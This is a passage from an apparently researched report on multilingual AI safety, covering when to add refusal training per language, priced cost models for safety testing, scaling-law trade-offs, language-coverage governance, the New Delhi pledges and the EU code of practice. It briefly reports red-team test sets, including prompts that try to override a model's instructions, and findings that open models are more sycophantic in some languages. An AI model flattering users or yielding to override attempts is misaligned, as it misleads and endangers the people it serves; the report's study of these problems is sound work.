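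These arguments concern the main training run, but for speakers of a language the release date matters most. Aya's refusal training came long after mT5's main run, but users still received it in the same release as the model's ability to answer them in their own language. A developer can reasonably leave refusal training in Hausa until after the main run. Leaving it until after people have started using the model in Hausa is much harder to defend, especially if the model is open and the first version will stay in circulation.

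### Comparing the two approaches at equal budget

The most useful evidence would come from an experiment that gave both approaches the same resources and compared the results. None of the three projects included one. Aya had a single base model, both Apertus models had the same tokenizer and toxicity filter, and the template study by Neuwinger and colleagues used models whose main training runs were over.

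The template study includes a smaller test of timing. The researchers gave the same safety training to two versions of Apertus 8B, one straight from its main run and one that had already been through the developers' own instruction training. The two were almost equally safe, giving unsafe answers to 1.5% and 1.4% of the harmful requests. The version straight from the main run refused slightly more harmless requests (7.7% against 6.3%) and was worse at maths (46.9% against 51.4%). So once the main run is over, it seems to make little difference to safety whether the safety examples come before or after other instruction training. The test can't show the effect of choices about tokenizers or training text, since both versions shared them.

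The four models in the template study allow an indirect comparison because their developers made different choices at the design stage. Their rates of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 21.5% before the extra training and from 1.3% to 2.9% afterwards. A good later fix can apparently even out large differences between finished models, at least on average across the study's 60 languages. If early choices do limit what later training can achieve, the limit would show up first in the weakest languages, where the tokenizer and the amount of text should matter most.

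An equal-budget experiment would need several models with the same number of parameters and the same total training. Some would get a fairer tokenizer, more text in the chosen languages and filtered data from the start. The others would train mostly on English text first and add the same languages later through continued training and refusal training. Researchers would compare each model's worst-language score, over-refusal rate and general ability, including in languages with very little text.

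Small models would make this affordable. The Apertus team tested eight mixes of training text on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 100 billion tokens for each, less than 1% of the tokens in the main run. But results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. The final phase of training, in which the size of each adjustment shrinks, improved the 8-billion-parameter Apertus about as expected but made surprisingly little difference to the 70-billion-parameter one. The team's best guess was that it had made the adjustments too small for the larger model from the start. Developers would therefore need to check small-model results about language timing on at least one large model before relying on them.

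## What it costs to add a language

The usual defence of starting in English is cost. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Most people use a model in only a few languages.
2. Each further language costs about the same, however many people speak it.
3. A model of fixed size gets worse at its existing languages when the developer adds more.
4. A developer can make the model safe in other languages later without spending more.

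If all four were true, each added language would cost as much as the last, serve fewer people and make the model slightly worse for everyone else, and there would be no downside to waiting.

### How many languages people use

Chat logs from early users support the claim that most chatbot use is in a few languages. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from a public collection of a million, gathered on a website where visitors try out chatbots. English made up 76.3% of the sample, although it is the language of about 25.9% of internet users. Chinese made up 1.8%, compared with 19.4% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once.

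In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) found a similar pattern in 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. Most other languages, even Arabic, appeared less than a hundredth as often as English.

But these logs show what people did with the models they had. Daepp and Slaughter compared models' average score in each language on a multilingual knowledge test with how much people used that language. Use stayed low and flat until the score reached about 65, then generally rose with it. African languages averaged 41.3 and barely appeared. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English exceeded the estimated share of the population who know English. Some people probably chose English because the chatbot worked better in it, but students and office workers, who are more likely to know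 English, may also have been the first to try the chatbot. The study is descriptive and can't separate these explanations. If poor quality does keep use low, a developer who waits for demand before improving a model in a language may wait a long time.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users on individual plans now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest in relative terms since July 2023. Burmese is also among the languages in which Shah and colleagues found open models most sycophantic. They didn't test ChatGPT, but their result shows that a language can have a million users on one product and still get little attention from other developers.

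OpenAI counts users rather than messages, so English could still account for most messages. Perhaps ten or twenty languages cover most users. That would be a good reason to start with those languages, but it is no longer a good reason to start with English alone.

### A safety test in ten languages, priced

Safety testing is the clearest case of a cost that doesn't depend on the number of speakers, because each language needs its own prompts and raters. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore, in which government AI safety institutes and offices tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages.

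The exercise is known for its "over 6,000" prompts, which is the total across languages. The English set had only 699 prompts: 251 on attempts to override a model's instructions, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Translating these into nine languages gives 6,291, though the true total may be a little lower because some languages had only partial translations. The Frontier Model Forum writes that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, which can be misread as 6,000 in each.

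The cost of such a test is

$$\text{cost} = \underbrace{(L-1)\,P\,t}_{\text{translation and review}} + \underbrace{L\,P\,M\,A\,R\,g}_{\text{rating}}$$

where $L$ is the number of languages including English, $P$ the number of prompts per language, $M$ the number of models, $A$ the number of answers per prompt and $R$ the number of raters per answer. The price of translating and reviewing one prompt is $t$, and the price of one rating is $g$.

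The prices here are assumptions, because Vij and colleagues don't give any. If a prompt averages 50 words, a translator charges 15 cents a word, and a second speaker reviews the result for 5 cents a word, then the cost per prompt, $t$, is 10 dollars. If a rating takes three minutes and raters earn 40 dollars an hour, the cost per rating, $g$, is 2 dollars. The table covers two models and gives costs in US dollars.

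| Design | Ratings | Translation and review | Rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 languages, one answer per prompt, one rater | 13,980 | 62,910 | 27,960 | 90,870 |
| 10 languages, one answer, three raters | 41,940 | 62,910 | 83,880 | 146,790 |
| 10 languages, three answers, three raters | 125,820 | 62,910 | 251,640 | 314,550 |
| 61 languages, one answer, one rater | 85,278 | 419,400 | 170,556 | 589,956 |

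The first row is closest to the joint test, which used a single run and few raters in most languages. The institutes also used some machine translation, checked by native speakers, so their translation probably cost less than estimated here. The estimate leaves out staff time for planning, human adversarial testing, and the refusal training a developer would need if the model failed.

At these prices, one more language costs 9,786 dollars in the simplest design and 32,154 dollars with three answers and three raters. The developer pays for translation once but for ratings every time it tests a new model, so ratings eventually become the larger cost.

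The formula assumes that the cost of testing a language does not depend on how many people speak it. *MuBench* (2025), a benchmark for 61 languages, lists 484 million native speakers of Spanish and 27 million of Uzbek. The simplest test would cost about 2 cents per thousand speakers in Spanish and 36 cents in Uzbek, which is 18 times as much but still very cheap. For a language with 100,000 speakers, it would cost about 10 cents per person. Testing in all 61 languages, whose native speakers make up over 60% of the world's population, would cost about 590,000 dollars. That is a lot for a university group but little for a company that spends billions on computing.

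The weakest part of this example is its assumption that prices are the same for every language. Translators and raters are harder to find in small languages, and they may charge more or take longer. If both prices doubled for Uzbek, the simplest test in Uzbek would cost 19,572 dollars. Small languages may therefore cost more than large ones, but at these sums that only slightly strengthens the case for leaving them until later.

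### What each answer costs

The cost of running a model depends on how many people use a language, while the price of a test does not. The running cost also depends on the tokenizer, because developers charge by the token and the same text takes many more tokens in some languages than in others.

*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) measured cost and quality together in 30 languages, mostly European. The median non-English language cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower. On the median model, Irish cost 2.2 times as much as English and scored 58% as well, or about a quarter of the value per dollar. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost more in all 29 other languages than in English, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost more in all of them except Chinese. However, Google's Gemma 4 gave better value in twelve languages than in English, led by Portuguese and Spanish.

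The differences are larger for some Asian scripts. According to *M-GATE* (2026), Khmer text takes about 13 times as many tokens as similar English text with the tokenizers of Mistral and NVIDIA. With Google's tokenizer, the worst script takes no more than 3.4 times as many. These ratios are relative to each tokenizer's own English token count, so a tokenizer that handles English inefficiently looks fairer than it is.

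A small language costs little to serve in total because few people use it, but each of its speakers may cost a lot. The developer pays for the extra tokens if the product is free, and customers pay for them if they buy access by the token. A developer who designs a tokenizer around English saves some effort before the main run, then pays more for every Khmer answer as long as the model is in use. People who argue for starting in English usually leave this cost out.

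### The effect on languages already in the model

The most detailed evidence on whether added languages weaken a model comes from Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*. They ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training text. The error, called the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. For a language $t$, their formula is

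$$\text{loss}_t = L_{\min} + A\,K^{\phi}\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,K^{\psi}\,D_t^{-\beta}$$

Here $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D_t$ the number of training tokens in language $t$. $L_{\min}$ is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data become. The middle term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the last is the extra loss from too little text in the language. The team estimated the remaining constants from the experiments.

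Two of the constants determine the effect of adding languages. The constant $\phi$ (phi) was 0.11, and because it is positive, the model's limited size reduces its performance slightly more with each added language. The constant $\psi$ (psi) was −0.04, and because it is negative, each language needs slightly less text of its own as others are added.

Suppose a developer wants $r$ times as many languages without making any of them worse. One way is to keep the middle and last terms at their old values. The model then has to grow by a factor of $r^{\phi/\alpha}$, and the text in each language changes by a factor of $r^{\psi/\beta}$, which is less than 1. With $r$ times as many languages, the total text grows by $r^{1+\psi/\beta}$. The computing needed for training is proportional to the model's size multiplied by the total text, so

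$$\frac{C'}{C} = r^{\,1+\phi/\alpha+\psi/\beta} = r^{0.97}$$

Quadrupling the number of languages requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much training text in total. Each language needs 32% less text, but training takes about 3.8 times as much computing.

The formula, in which computing grows almost in proportion to the number of languages, overstates the cost of adding most languages because it assumes that every language gets the same amount of training text. Most languages have far less. Zamir and colleagues classify a language as low-resource if it has at most 2 billion words of web text. Even at five tokens per word, that is 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 15 trillion that Apertus processed, so adding one such language hardly changes the cost of the run.

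*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), by Foroutan, Teiletche and two colleagues, all of whom also worked on Apertus, tested something closer to what developers do. The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and divided the rest among 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 languages. When each language kept its natural share of web text, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. English benchmark scores were 50.1% with 25 languages and 49.6% with 400, a difference well within the margin of error.

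Results were worse when the team gave small languages more than their natural share of the training data. English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the average loss in other languages rose by up to about 0.1. The team attributes this to the poor quality of much of the text in very small languages, which the model then saw more often.

The two studies measure different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Longpre and colleagues estimated what it takes to make a model equally good in many languages. Foroutan and colleagues found that a developer can add hundreds of languages with almost no loss in English performance, provided the model trains on very little text in the new ones. This mostly disadvantages speakers of the new languages, because the model has had so little training in them.

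Foroutan and colleagues also trained a model on only English for the first quarter of its run and on the full mixture after that. Its final loss in the other languages was about the same as that of a model trained on the full mixture from the start, and it was better at English because it had seen more English text. So a few months' delay inside the main run seems harmless. The experiment doesn't cover adding the other languages after the main run has finished in English, and all the models used a tokenizer chosen for its wide language coverage.

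Other studies do find a loss from adding languages, but on narrow tasks. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) looks at models that turn non-standard spellings into standard ones. Performance fell by about 40% once a model handled 12 languages, even though the total training data grew with each language. With the total held fixed, it fell by about 52%. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) compares older models with fewer than 200 million parameters. The multilingual ones were worse than single-language models of the same size at telling apart the meanings of a word. These results may have little bearing on current models, some of which are thousands of times larger, since Longpre and colleagues found that the penalty for adding languages shrinks as models grow.

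A larger model can also make up for missing text. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) estimates that, on maths questions in several languages, doubling a model's parameters helps about as much as having 15 times more web text in the language. A model would have to be about three times larger to do equally well in Marathi. This is expensive, though, because the larger model then has to answer every user in every language.

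### Paying later

In the template study by Neuwinger and colleagues, a late round of training reduced unsafe answers in many languages at once, which supports the idea that developers can leave safety work until later. But the training also reduced the models' general ability somewhat, so a developer who adds safety later for the same money may still end up with a worse model.

Training after the main run can also reduce accuracy more in some languages than in others. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares models before and after this stage in 101 languages and calls the lost accuracy an "alignment tax". In Google's Gemma 3, accuracy fell most in low-resource languages, even in the largest version. Among the largest models in each family, the average loss ranged from 1.4% for TinyAya, which has 3.35 billion parameters, to 30.9% for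 Gemma 4. These models were about equally accurate beforehand, so the difference probably comes from how each developer trains its models after the main run. A developer with a good method may lose very little accuracy by adding safety training later.

The clearest extra cost of delay is in testing. A change that makes a model safer in Hausa can also change its behaviour in Hindi, so the developer has to test the earlier languages again. Suppose a developer adds ten languages one at a time and tests all the languages so far after each addition. That takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 language tests, compared with 10 if it adds them all together. In the example above, with one rater per answer, ratings would cost 153,780 dollars instead of 27,960. Adding the languages in two groups of five would take 15 tests. The difference is also smaller for a developer that retests every language at each release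 anyway.

Adding a language to an existing model can take less training than building a new one. Longpre and colleagues compared training a model for one language from scratch with continuing to train an existing multilingual model. Continuing worked better with less than about 144 billion tokens of training, and starting from scratch worked better with more than 283 billion. Few languages have that much text, so continuing is the better choice for most of them. However, the existing model had already learned from many languages, and the team measured only its ability in the added language, not how much it forgot of the others. Their result supports training lightly on many languages from the start and improving some later, but it provides much less evidence about starting with English alone.

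### Scarce experts, export controls and leaks

Any careful fluent speaker can rate most answers about theft or insults. For the most dangerous subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum wants the tests designed and the answers graded by people who are both native speakers and experts in the subject. Few people are both. Higher fees might attract those who are available, but training more, which the Forum recommends investing in, will take years. A developer could instead pair a virologist who doesn't speak Telugu, for example, with a translator who doesn't know virology. But the virologist would then be grading a translation, in which a small error could make a dangerous answer look useless.

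Export controls further limit who can review the test questions in each country. US rules on arms and on technology with both civilian and military uses, and similar rules elsewhere, may cover a question's technical content. A developer that finds the right expert may still need legal advice or a government licence before showing that person the questions. These costs depend on the number of countries involved as well as the number of languages.

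Each extra person or service that handles the questions could also leak them. The Forum lists translators, machine translation services and annotation platforms that nobody has vetted for this kind of material. Suppose each has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, and each language needs three. The chance of at least one leak is then about 3% with one language and about 45% with twenty. The real probabilities are unknown, but the risk grows with every language unless the developer uses the same few trusted people for all of them, and those people don't speak all twenty languages.

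Leaked test questions may contain technical details that help an attacker. They may also end up in the training text of future models, which could then do well on the test because they have seen the questions. This contamination is harder to notice when the leaked copy is in another language. If all the versions are translations of the same English questions, one leak can spoil the test in every language.

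The Frontier Model Forum's members develop AI models and would have to pay for these tests, so they have some incentive to present the tests as difficult. Still, the obstacles seem real. They apply mostly to a small class of highly sensitive tests, so they are not a good reason to skip ordinary safety tests in Arabic or Swahili.

### Cheaper tests and the cost of skipping them

Developers can reduce these costs by generating prompts with language models. The 1.8 million requests that Neuwinger and colleagues generated this way would have cost about 18 million dollars at the 10 dollars per prompt assumed above. People reviewed only a sample, making 600 judgements across 11 languages. The method saves the most money in languages where speakers are hardest to find.

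Peppin and colleagues recommend combining a small amount of expensive human work with a large amount of cheaper translation. Their example is the Aya Evaluation Suite, which has 250 human-written prompts in each of seven languages and 200 prompts machine-translated into 101 languages. The suite tests the quality of open-ended answers, but a safety test could divide its budget the same way.

Sharing tests reduces the cost per developer. In the joint exercise, each institute rated answers in one to three languages, and Singapore published the translated prompts. A developer that reuses them saves the translation cost, which is 69% of the total in the simplest design above. It still has to pay for ratings, and published prompts gradually end up in training data. For dangerous subjects, the Frontier Model Forum proposes shared tests with restricted access and regular replacement, and suggests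 that government AI institutes could provide the secure systems and find the experts. Several developers would then share the cost of scarce experts, but a leak would spoil the test for all of them.

The cost argument also leaves out what happens when a developer skips a test and the model fails. Let $F$ be the cost of testing a language before release, $p$ the chance that the test would catch a serious failure, and $H$ the cost of that failure if it reached users, including the harm and the extra cost of a rushed repair. Testing is worth the money if

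$$F < p\,H$$

Testing with the simplest design costs 9,786 dollars. If it has a 5% chance of catching a serious failure, it pays for itself on average if such a failure would cost more than about 196,000 dollars. If the chance is 1%, the failure would have to cost more than about 979,000 dollars.

There seem to be no published estimates of $H$ for a failure in a particular language, so a developer has to guess. The guess depends heavily on whose losses the developer counts. If a model gives someone dangerous medical advice in Burmese, the user and their family bear most of the harm, while the developer may lose very little, especially if few journalists or regulators read Burmese. A developer that counts only its own losses could reasonably conclude that testing Burmese isn't worth 9,786 dollars, but including Burmese speakers' losses could easily reverse that conclusion.

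## Who decides which languages are covered

Someone at each developer decides whether to count Burmese speakers' losses in that calculation, but very little public evidence shows who. Developers publish lists of languages and sometimes test results. No major company seems to have said publicly how it chose the languages, who wrote the safety policy behind the tests, or who could have stopped a release because of bad results in one language.

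### Inside the developer

The best first-hand accounts of how languages are chosen come from open research projects. The Aya team left out Wolof because their base model didn't cover it, and the Apertus team built toxicity filters for only nine languages. In both cases, earlier models and existing data had already determined much of the choice before anyone could consider speakers' needs.

Companies reveal less about how they choose languages. In an interview reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In India, Language Is AI's Next Infrastructure Challenge*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's work on Indian languages by saying that models are better in the languages they are trained on most, and that a model that works well only in English would exclude millions of people. Anthropic had just improved its Sonnet 4.6 model in ten Indic languages.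 India had also become the company's second-largest market, according to Nolan (2026) in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Inclusion and revenue are both reasons to cover Indian languages, so this case can't show which mattered more.

They conflict when a language has many poor speakers. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, doubts that companies alone will reach the world's poorest people soon enough. Brookings' *Closing the gap* uses the example of translation tools to suggest that large companies may prefer improving many high-resource languages to supporting a few low-resource ones well. Both organizations are outside the companies and infer their motives from results.

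People who hold language data also have some say in which languages are covered. The Center for Global Development points out that conversations about farming can improve a model's answers about health, so a dataset can be useful beyond its original purpose. But if the owner charges for the data, some developers will leave it out.

Language specialists inside a company can influence its plans. A Microsoft researcher who works on multilingual evaluation describes collaborating with product groups, building a team of applied scientists in Bangalore and contributing to the company's strategy for multilingual products. Some of this research has gone into Microsoft's Copilot tools for office work, which support 52 languages. But there seems to be no public evidence on whether language staff at any large developer can also delay a release.

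There is also little evidence on where companies' safety policies come from. Many people assume that a central team writes the policy in English and others translate it. This is plausible for American companies and fits how researchers work, since the Aya team and Neuwinger and colleagues both started from harmful requests in English. Some differences between languages may not be deliberate, as Anthropic acknowledged when it found that Claude's values varied in ways it hadn't chosen.

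### One central team or many local ones

A single central team can apply one standard to every language and take responsibility for the results. It can also see differences between languages that local teams would miss. In Anthropic's comparison of Claude's values across languages, for example, someone reading only the Hindi answers could not have known that the Russian ones were less warm.

A central team may not know what to look for. *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that builds tests with outside experts, gives an example in a mixture of Hindi and English. A woman tells a chatbot that her husband sometimes hits her, and she asks what she can do to be safe, though she doesn't want him to go to jail. A useful answer depends on Indian law and on what help she can get without starting a criminal case. A grader who knew only American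 services might well approve an answer that was no use to her.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West, so a set of health test questions translated from English may leave out what Indian users need to ask. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project addressed this by building a set of tests called Samiksha with India's community health workers, who knew which terms people use and how long they like answers to be.

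Local testers can also find many problems. The Frontier Model Forum describes an exercise run by Singapore's media and technology regulator, in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tested models for stereotypes in regional languages. They elicited over 1,000 stereotypes, including ethnic, geographic and gender biases specific to particular communities.

Regional developers go further by building their own models. Sarvam AI, based in Bengaluru, is probably the best example in Asia. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Sarvam introduced two models for 22 Indian languages, the larger with 105 billion parameters. The Indian government supports this kind of work through a programme that had identified 20 proposals for Indian models, three of which had launched by February 2026, according to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*.

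There is some evidence that a local focus improves a model's behaviour as well as its fluency. In the sycophancy tests by Shah and colleagues, an earlier Sarvam model did best of the six models in the low-resource group. However, it did badly in the group that included Assamese and Odia, both spoken in India, so a regional developer can also neglect languages of its own region.

In Africa, Lelapa AI sells transcription and content analysis in Afrikaans, isiZulu and Sesotho. It also works with Masakhane, a community of researchers who study African languages, according to Tech Policy Press' *Local AI research groups are preserving non-English languages in the digital age*, which describes both. Brookings argues that small local projects can translate better than large companies because their teams understand the context. This is evidence about translation quality, but whether such projects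 also produce safer models is mostly untested.

A drawback of local work is fragmentation. UNDP's *Harnessing Multilingual AI for Industrial Development Growth and Powering Local Communities* warns that scattered efforts with few places to coordinate have less impact and delay the spread of approaches that work. In safety testing, fragmentation can also make scores impossible to compare across languages. Suppose a Hindi team counts a bare refusal to a suicidal user as safe, while a Swahili team requires the model to direct the user to help. The Hindi score could be higher even if the model behaved identically in both languages, and nobody could apply a worst-language target.

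Outside partners often have knowledge but no authority. Bhatia and colleagues write that technology companies consult external experts only sporadically and often as an afterthought, and that company programmes for outside researchers let the company pick the evaluators. Three of the four work for advocacy or research centres that would like a larger role, so they have an interest in making this complaint, though it is credible.

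A developer could have a central team set the common standard and grading rules and take responsibility for the release, while local teams or partners write the tests for local harms. This would make a difference only if a bad local result could delay all or part of a release. In a hosted product, the developer could delay support for that language or add a filter. It can't do this with an open model, because people download the whole model at once, so a local veto would have to block the entire release. Few companies would accept that for a language with a small market.

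By paying for data, governments and foundations can change which languages are worth working on. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* describes programmes backed by the UK, Canada, Germany, Japan, Sweden and the Gates Foundation to make AI accessible in more than 40 African languages. Companies also fund some of this work. Microsoft's *AI for Europe, in Europe's own languages* describes a centre in Strasbourg that works with European organisations to expand multilingual data. These programmes give local organisations more influence over what a model can learn than over when a company releases it.

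### What researchers get rewarded for

Developers rely on published tests and data, so researchers' incentives also affect coverage. Yong and colleagues surveyed safety papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology. They found that 25.0% of papers on a single non-English language appeared in workshops rather than at conferences, compared with 17.0% of English-only papers and 19.2% of papers on several languages.

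Conferences carry more prestige than workshops, and Yong and colleagues conclude that research on languages other than English faces a higher barrier at conferences. They also suspect that reviewers prefer papers covering many languages to papers on one. But they could count only published papers, so they don't know what reviewers rejected. Some researchers may have chosen a workshop because it covered their exact topic, such as gender bias.

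The numbers are also small. The survey's yearly counts add up to only 49 papers that weren't English-only, including those on several languages. Even if each had covered only one language, 25% would be about 12 papers and 17% about 8, so the difference is roughly four papers at most.

The survey gives firmer evidence of how much work exists in each language. English-only papers rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, and all others from 1 to 35. The gap in the number of papers widened, as Yong and colleagues say, but papers on other languages made up about 23% of the total in 2024, nearly the same share as in 2023 and a higher one than in 2020. Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as many papers as English. Afrikaans appeared in one paper, which covered around 30 languages.

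If reviewers do reward breadth, researchers have a reason to add Afrikaans to a long list of languages but little reason to spend a year studying harms that only Afrikaans speakers would recognise. A central safety team most needs studies of those harms, because it can't easily do them itself.

Half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never mentioned which language they had studied, so a reader could easily assume their results hold for all languages. All the papers that were not English-only named their languages. As an easy remedy, Yong and colleagues propose that the ACL's organisers make public the field for languages studied that is already in its submission system. Yong and colleagues also suggest conference themes and shared competitions on multilingual safety, which would give researchers a more prestigious place to publish such work.

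### The New Delhi commitments

The most direct outside pressure on companies came at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in a series of international AI summits. On 19 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges by companies. The Asia Group, a consultancy, lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

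The first pledge is to publish statistics on how people use AI, and the second is to evaluate multilingual capabilities. The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) reports that companies will run these evaluations "on a subset of languages and cultural contexts" while keeping "flexibility on the choice of tools, benchmarks" and AI systems. They will also work with local organisations on tests for under-represented languages. According to the pledge document, as quoted in Mint's *AI Summit* (2026), signatories also "aspire to improve AI performance and high-quality experiences for users across the globe".

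This wording leaves nearly every decision with the company. It sets no minimum number of languages and no pass mark. Hindustan Times' *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* describes the subset as under-represented languages, which would be a stronger promise, but the other two reports don't limit it that way. Under their wording, a company could choose Hindi and Spanish.

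The quoted passages are also about performance. They don't mention harmful requests or refusals, although Nolan calls the two pledges safety commitments. OpenAI's IndQA, which IBM's *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?* describes as a test of reasoning and cultural knowledge in 12 languages, would fit the second pledge, but a good score on it is not evidence that a model handles a dangerous request in Tamil safely.

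The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that risks from child safety to loss of control were discussed in the corridors but left out of the official outcome. Bhatia and colleagues welcomed the language pledge as a "massive step forward" but worried that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to tell the communities they consulted what has improved.

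Little visible progress has followed. The companies set the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, as their deadline for the usage statistics. Press reports give no deadline for the language tests. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process, an international framework for voluntary reporting, but as of early October 2026 no signatory seems to have published a report on the second pledge.

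A month before the summit, the Collective Intelligence Project announced that it would launch tests there with Anthropic, so the pledge can't have prompted them. Anthropic also has Indian partners for local evaluations, including Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. The clearest later response is the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief, which cites the commitments as recognition of the gap in testing. Its advice covers only weapons and cyberattacks, and it doesn't commit any company to testing a particular language.

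CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger focus on linguistic diversity* reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Cornell Global AI Initiative have since raised the issue in a joint submission to the UN's dialogue on AI governance. Bhatia and one of her co-authors have worked on these questions at the Center. The submission identifies the lack of high-quality data in most languages as a central constraint.

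### What the law requires

The European Union has the most relevant binding rules. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms linked to the most powerful capabilities. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that a company following the code meets its legal duties, which gives companies a strong incentive to sign.

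The code organises its safety work by type of risk. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provisions on companies' safety frameworks, incident reports and documentation do not require separate testing for each language.

A regulator could still argue for such tests. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires evaluations to have "external validity", so that results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A company can show this by documenting how the test differs from real use and how diverse the test conditions are. Language is an obvious difference when testing for manipulation, and a company that had tested only in English would struggle to show that its results covered what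 the model could do to Polish voters.

The code's rules on serious incidents create a similar indirect pressure. Companies agree to look for incidents in police and media reports and on social media, much of which will be in local languages. They must report a death linked to their model within ten days, but that period starts only when they learn of the model's involvement. A company that can't read Maltese news could therefore overlook an incident in Malta without breaching the deadline.

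The code gives modest support to both sides of the organisational argument. Companies must describe who is responsible for managing systemic risk, which favours a clear central team, but they also recognise the importance of involving civil society and other affected groups. The code will reach few regional developers. The experts who led the drafting wrote, in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations.

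Laws elsewhere may require safety tests by language. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor Bhatia and colleagues mention one, although both would have had good reason to. This is only weak evidence that no such law exists, since neither set out to survey the law. India chose a voluntary approach to languages in the same month that it adopted binding rules on AI-generated content. Mint reports that those rules require platforms to remove unlawful deepfakes within three hours of a government or court order.

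## Writing test questions in many languages

A developer testing a model in Swahili needs harmful and harmless requests in Swahili. It can translate an English set, adapt one to local facts and customs (researchers call this transcreation), or have Swahili speakers write prompts from scratch. The resulting tests measure different things, so the same model can score differently on each.

| Method | What it can measure | Typical errors | Price in comparability |
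|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | whether a model handles the same request equally safely in two languages | softened or changed harm, unnatural wording, no purely local harms | low, if the translation is faithful |
| Adaptation | how a model handles the same kind of harm in a form local people would recognise | a more or less serious request than the original, wrong local details | moderate, because paired requests no longer match exactly |
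| Native writing | harms that speakers know about, in words they would use | the blind spots of a few writers, uneven severity | high, because requests have no counterpart in other languages |

### A school report in translation

Suppose an English test includes the question "How can I doctor my school report before my parents see it?" A good model would decline to help with the forgery. A translator who doesn't know this use of "doctor" might write a question that means "How can I get a doctor to read my school report before my parents see it?" The new question is fluent and harmless. If a model answers it helpfully, a grader who compares the answer with the English original may mark it unsafe because the model didn't refuse. A grader who sees only the translation will probably mark it safe, so the model passes without being asked about forgery.

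Smaller translation mistakes are harder to catch. If the translator writes "correct" instead of "doctor" (falsify), most of the sentence keeps its meaning, but the request is no longer dishonest. The model can then reasonably suggest asking the school to fix the error.

Adapting a test question to local life can make it more natural but harder to compare with the original. In a country where schools publish marks in an app, pupils have no paper report to alter, so an adapter might have the pupil ask how to change the marks in the app. This version involves breaking into a computer system, so a model might refuse it even if it helped with the paper version. A local writer who is told only to cover cheating at school might ask how to copy a parent's signature into a homework booklet. This could be the most realistic question, but it differs from the English one in so many ways that comparing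 the two answers would show little about the effect of language.

### Checking a translation

Researchers have started to define what counts as a faithful translation of a harmful request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a study of models that can search for information, requires a translation to keep the requested action, its target, any constraints and the level of detail. A translation fails if it adds a warning or becomes a different request. The researchers then recalculated their results using only the translations that passed, a check that any team with translated prompts can run. Compared with English, harm still rose in the closed models and the larger open ones, and still fell in the smaller open ones.

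Tone is harder to agree on. Zhang and colleagues rated translations from 1 to 5 and allowed a formal translation of a casual request to score no more than 4. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri told their translators to use a formal or neutral style unless the context demanded something else, and to flag harmful phrases they couldn't translate instead of softening them. Reviewers checked only 50 to 100 of the 500 prompts in each language.

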